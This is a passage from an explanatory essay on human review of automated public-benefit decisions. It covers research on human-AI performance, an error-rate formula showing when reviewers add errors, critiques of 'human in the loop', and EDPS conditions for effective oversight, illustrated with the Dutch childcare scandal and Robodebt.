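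*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, a person working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Performance fell in tasks that involved making a decision and rose in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. Combining the two reduced performance when the AI was better than the person and improved it when the person was better.

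Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, infer from this that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. That does not follow, because the finding compares the combination with whichever of the two does better alone, not with earlier outcomes. Suppose an officer alone decides 80% of claims correctly, a program alone 95%, and the two together 90%. The combination is worse than the program, but it gives Ana a better chance of a correct decision than the officer alone would. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people with AI did better on average than people without it.

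The finding's implications for a city depend on how it would otherwise decide claims. Giving officers a program will probably improve their decisions if they now decide every claim by themselves. But if the program already decides more accurately than they do, asking them to approve each result may make the decisions worse.

The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so their measurements of AI performance are out of date. Models have since become much more capable, so the AI probably outperforms the reviewer more often now, and in the experiments adding a person reduced accuracy in such cases. Less is known about reviewers at work. Wilson and colleagues propose surveys on how often these staff override AI, and direct observation of their work.

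### How review can add errors

A short formula explains why a conscientious reviewer can make the results worse. Let *e* be the share of the machine's decisions that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly overturns. If a person reviews every decision, the error rate afterwards is:

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Two kinds of error remain after human review: those the reviewer misses and those the reviewer adds. Suppose, for illustration, that a city makes 10,000 automated decisions, of which 5% are wrong. Its officers catch 40% of the errors but wrongly overturn 3% of the correct decisions. They correct 200 of the 500 errors and miss 300, but they also turn 285 of the 9,500 correct decisions into errors. The city ends up with 585 errors, so review has raised its error rate from 5% to 5.85%.

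Review reduces errors only if *ed* is greater than *(1 − e)f*, which means the officers must correct more decisions than they spoil. With the same officers, the result depends heavily on how good the machine is:

| Machine's error rate | Error rate after review | Review helps only if *f* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14.4% | 10% |
| 5% | 5.85% | 2.1% |
| 1% | 3.57% | 0.4% |

The officers work in the same way with either program, but they help greatly when the program is poor and do harm when it is excellent. They may also catch a smaller share of the errors as the program improves, since the EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when mistakes are rare. The EDPS also quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that operators have to supervise systems installed because they did the job better than the operators.

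The formula gives all errors equal weight, although a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a small overpayment. A city can limit the damage by having officers review only refusals, or only cases the program marks as uncertain.

The formula also shows why an agreement rate is very weak evidence about the quality of review unless somebody also knows which decisions were wrong. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. Critics often use this figure as evidence of rubber-stamping. The officers in Ana's city change 485 of 10,000 decisions, so they agree with the program 95.15% of the time, and they make its results worse. Perfect officers would change only the 500 wrong decisions, so they would agree with it 95% of the time.

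### Review on request

Most of the rights described in earlier sections give a review only to people who ask for one. Officers therefore never reopen most correct decisions, which avoids many of the cases where they would wrongly overturn one, but most errors also go uncorrected.

If, again for illustration, 10% of the people affected by the same 500 errors contest the decision, officers see 50 of the errors, catch 40% of them and correct 20. The other 480 remain, and officers may also wrongly overturn some correct decisions. Officers would correct 40 errors if they became twice as good at spotting them, or 100 if their detection rate stayed the same but half of the people affected contested the decision.

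The Dutch data suggest that 10% is not an especially pessimistic assumption. The nearly 93,000 reviewed applications led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals. If all the objections came from people whose benefits were cut or stopped by staff, only about 6% of that group objected. Some of the others will have agreed with the correction. But Amnesty International found that parents who asked which information was wrong or missing often received no answer, and it is hard to object to a decision without knowing the reason for it.

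Many people did not get as far as objecting. In the benefits office's sample of 600 childcare files selected by the model, staff had written to 448 applicants to ask for evidence, and 221 of them had not sent a complete answer. Staff sent a reminder to only 71 of them. The office chose the sample to include a range of outcomes, so the proportions may not hold for all applicants. A single unanswered letter is weak evidence that someone is not entitled to a benefit, and if the right to object also begins with a letter, it will miss many of the same people.

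High success rates among people who complain can also be misleading, because people who don't complain may have weaker cases, or may have good ones and not know they can object.

A successful complaint can help many more people if the organisation looks for others like it. Suppose 150 of the city's 500 errors come from treating back payments as wages, and Ana's is among the 20 that officers correct. Changing only her result helps one person, but if the city searches its records for the same mistake, it can help the other 149 without waiting for them to complain.

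### The case against relying on oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher on public policy and technology, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that they rest on an "uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively, when the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. He also thinks the policies cause harm, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the employee who supervises it, and can blame that employee when something goes wrong.

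Green wants institutions to take over much of this responsibility. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

This would have been a serious obstacle to Robodebt, because someone would have had to defend dividing annual income by 26. It would help less in unusual cases. People reviewing a benefits program in advance cannot foresee every kind of payment that will appear on a bank statement, so Ana would still need an officer who could look at her payslip. Green's criticism is strongest against using oversight to excuse a bad system, and it does not show that people should lose the chance to have a mistake corrected.

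Green's point about blame resembles Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", which the European Group on Ethics took up in 2018. In Elish's account, a moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator", whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

The EDPS gives an example that partly fits this description. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television programme on her phone. American investigators found that her distraction had prevented her from reacting in time, and that Uber had not done enough to make sure its drivers paid attention. The driver was partly responsible for the crash, so she was not just a scapegoat. But a company that asks someone to watch a car drive itself for hours can expect their attention to wander, and blaming only the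 driver would leave the next driver with the same task.

Wilson and colleagues criticise the phrase "human in the loop". They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. The idea of a loop comes from robotics, where sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine. A person in that loop receives the information and can change what the machine does. A benefits program has no such loop, because the letter goes to Ana and nothing automatically comes back. Wilson and colleagues also think the phrase confuses being informed with being in control, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" without expecting them to act.

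The complaint that "human in the loop" is vague is fair, but Baum and Laux's causal test gives the phrase a definite meaning. The test is whether the process can produce a decision without the person. A company could use the phrase truthfully in this sense without saying whether the person catches any errors. When an organisation mentions a human in the loop, Wilson and colleagues suggest asking what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it.

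### What makes oversight work

The EDPS adopts four conditions from an interdisciplinary study by Sterz and colleagues, all of which it treats as necessary for effective oversight. The overseer must have:

- a way to intervene and override the system
- enough information to judge its decisions
- the freedom to use that power
- intentions that suit the task, such as wanting the decisions to be fair

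The scandals show how much damage one missing condition can do. The Dutch reviewers could change the amount of a benefit but did not know why the model had selected the file. Robodebt's staff had the power and the understanding but pursued the wrong aim because of their targets. Some advisers in the Polish job centres were not free to override the system. Article 14 of the AI Act deals mainly with the overseer's tools and understanding, while the other two conditions depend on how the employer runs the office.

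Time for review is the simplest thing for an employer to provide, but also the most expensive. An officer who spends ten minutes on each of 300 refusals needs 50 hours, which is more than a working week. If a city bought the system to save those hours, it will be tempted to measure officers by the number of files they finish. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) wants employers to give reviewers enough time and ensure that nobody fears consequences for disagreeing with the system.

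Training helps most when it includes the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which people who had seen a system make mistakes during training showed less automation bias afterwards. The officers in Ana's city could practise on old claims that the program got wrong, including some with back payments. A general lecture on automation bias would cost less but would not teach them which kinds of income the program gets wrong.

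Judging a case before seeing the program's result can reduce automation bias. In some hospitals, radiologists are encouraged to make their own assessment before they see the AI's. An officer could similarly estimate Ana's income from her bank statement before looking at the program's €2,500, and would then have to explain the difference. This uses up much of the time the program was supposed to save, so it makes most sense for refusals and other decisions that would do serious harm if they were wrong.

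Airport security uses a method that could measure whether reviewers are paying attention. Software called Threat Image Projection unpredictably inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and immediately tells screeners whether they spotted them. A benefits office could do the same with invented claims. If it planted 50 wrong refusals and its officers caught 20, it would have a real estimate of *d*. It should also plant correct refusals to estimate *f*, because officers who overturned every refusal would score perfectly on a test containing only errors.

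Offices that cannot review every decision can check a sample, but the EDPS warns that this usually happens after the decisions have taken effect. A small random sample can also miss a fault that affects few people. For example, if a fault affects only claims with back payments, and one claim in 500 has them, a sample of 100 claims has about an 82% chance of containing none. The EDPS therefore recommends checking more often where the risk is high or the system's output is uncertain, and giving affected people a way to report mistakes directly to those who run the system.

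Even good reviewers cannot repair every system. The EDPS wants the law to prohibit systems that violate fundamental rights, rather than leave staff to correct the results. Under the Dutch model, for example, a fair reviewer could have approved every application from a parent without Dutch citizenship, but by then the model had singled those parents out, and new applicants among them had waited for their money while others were paid.
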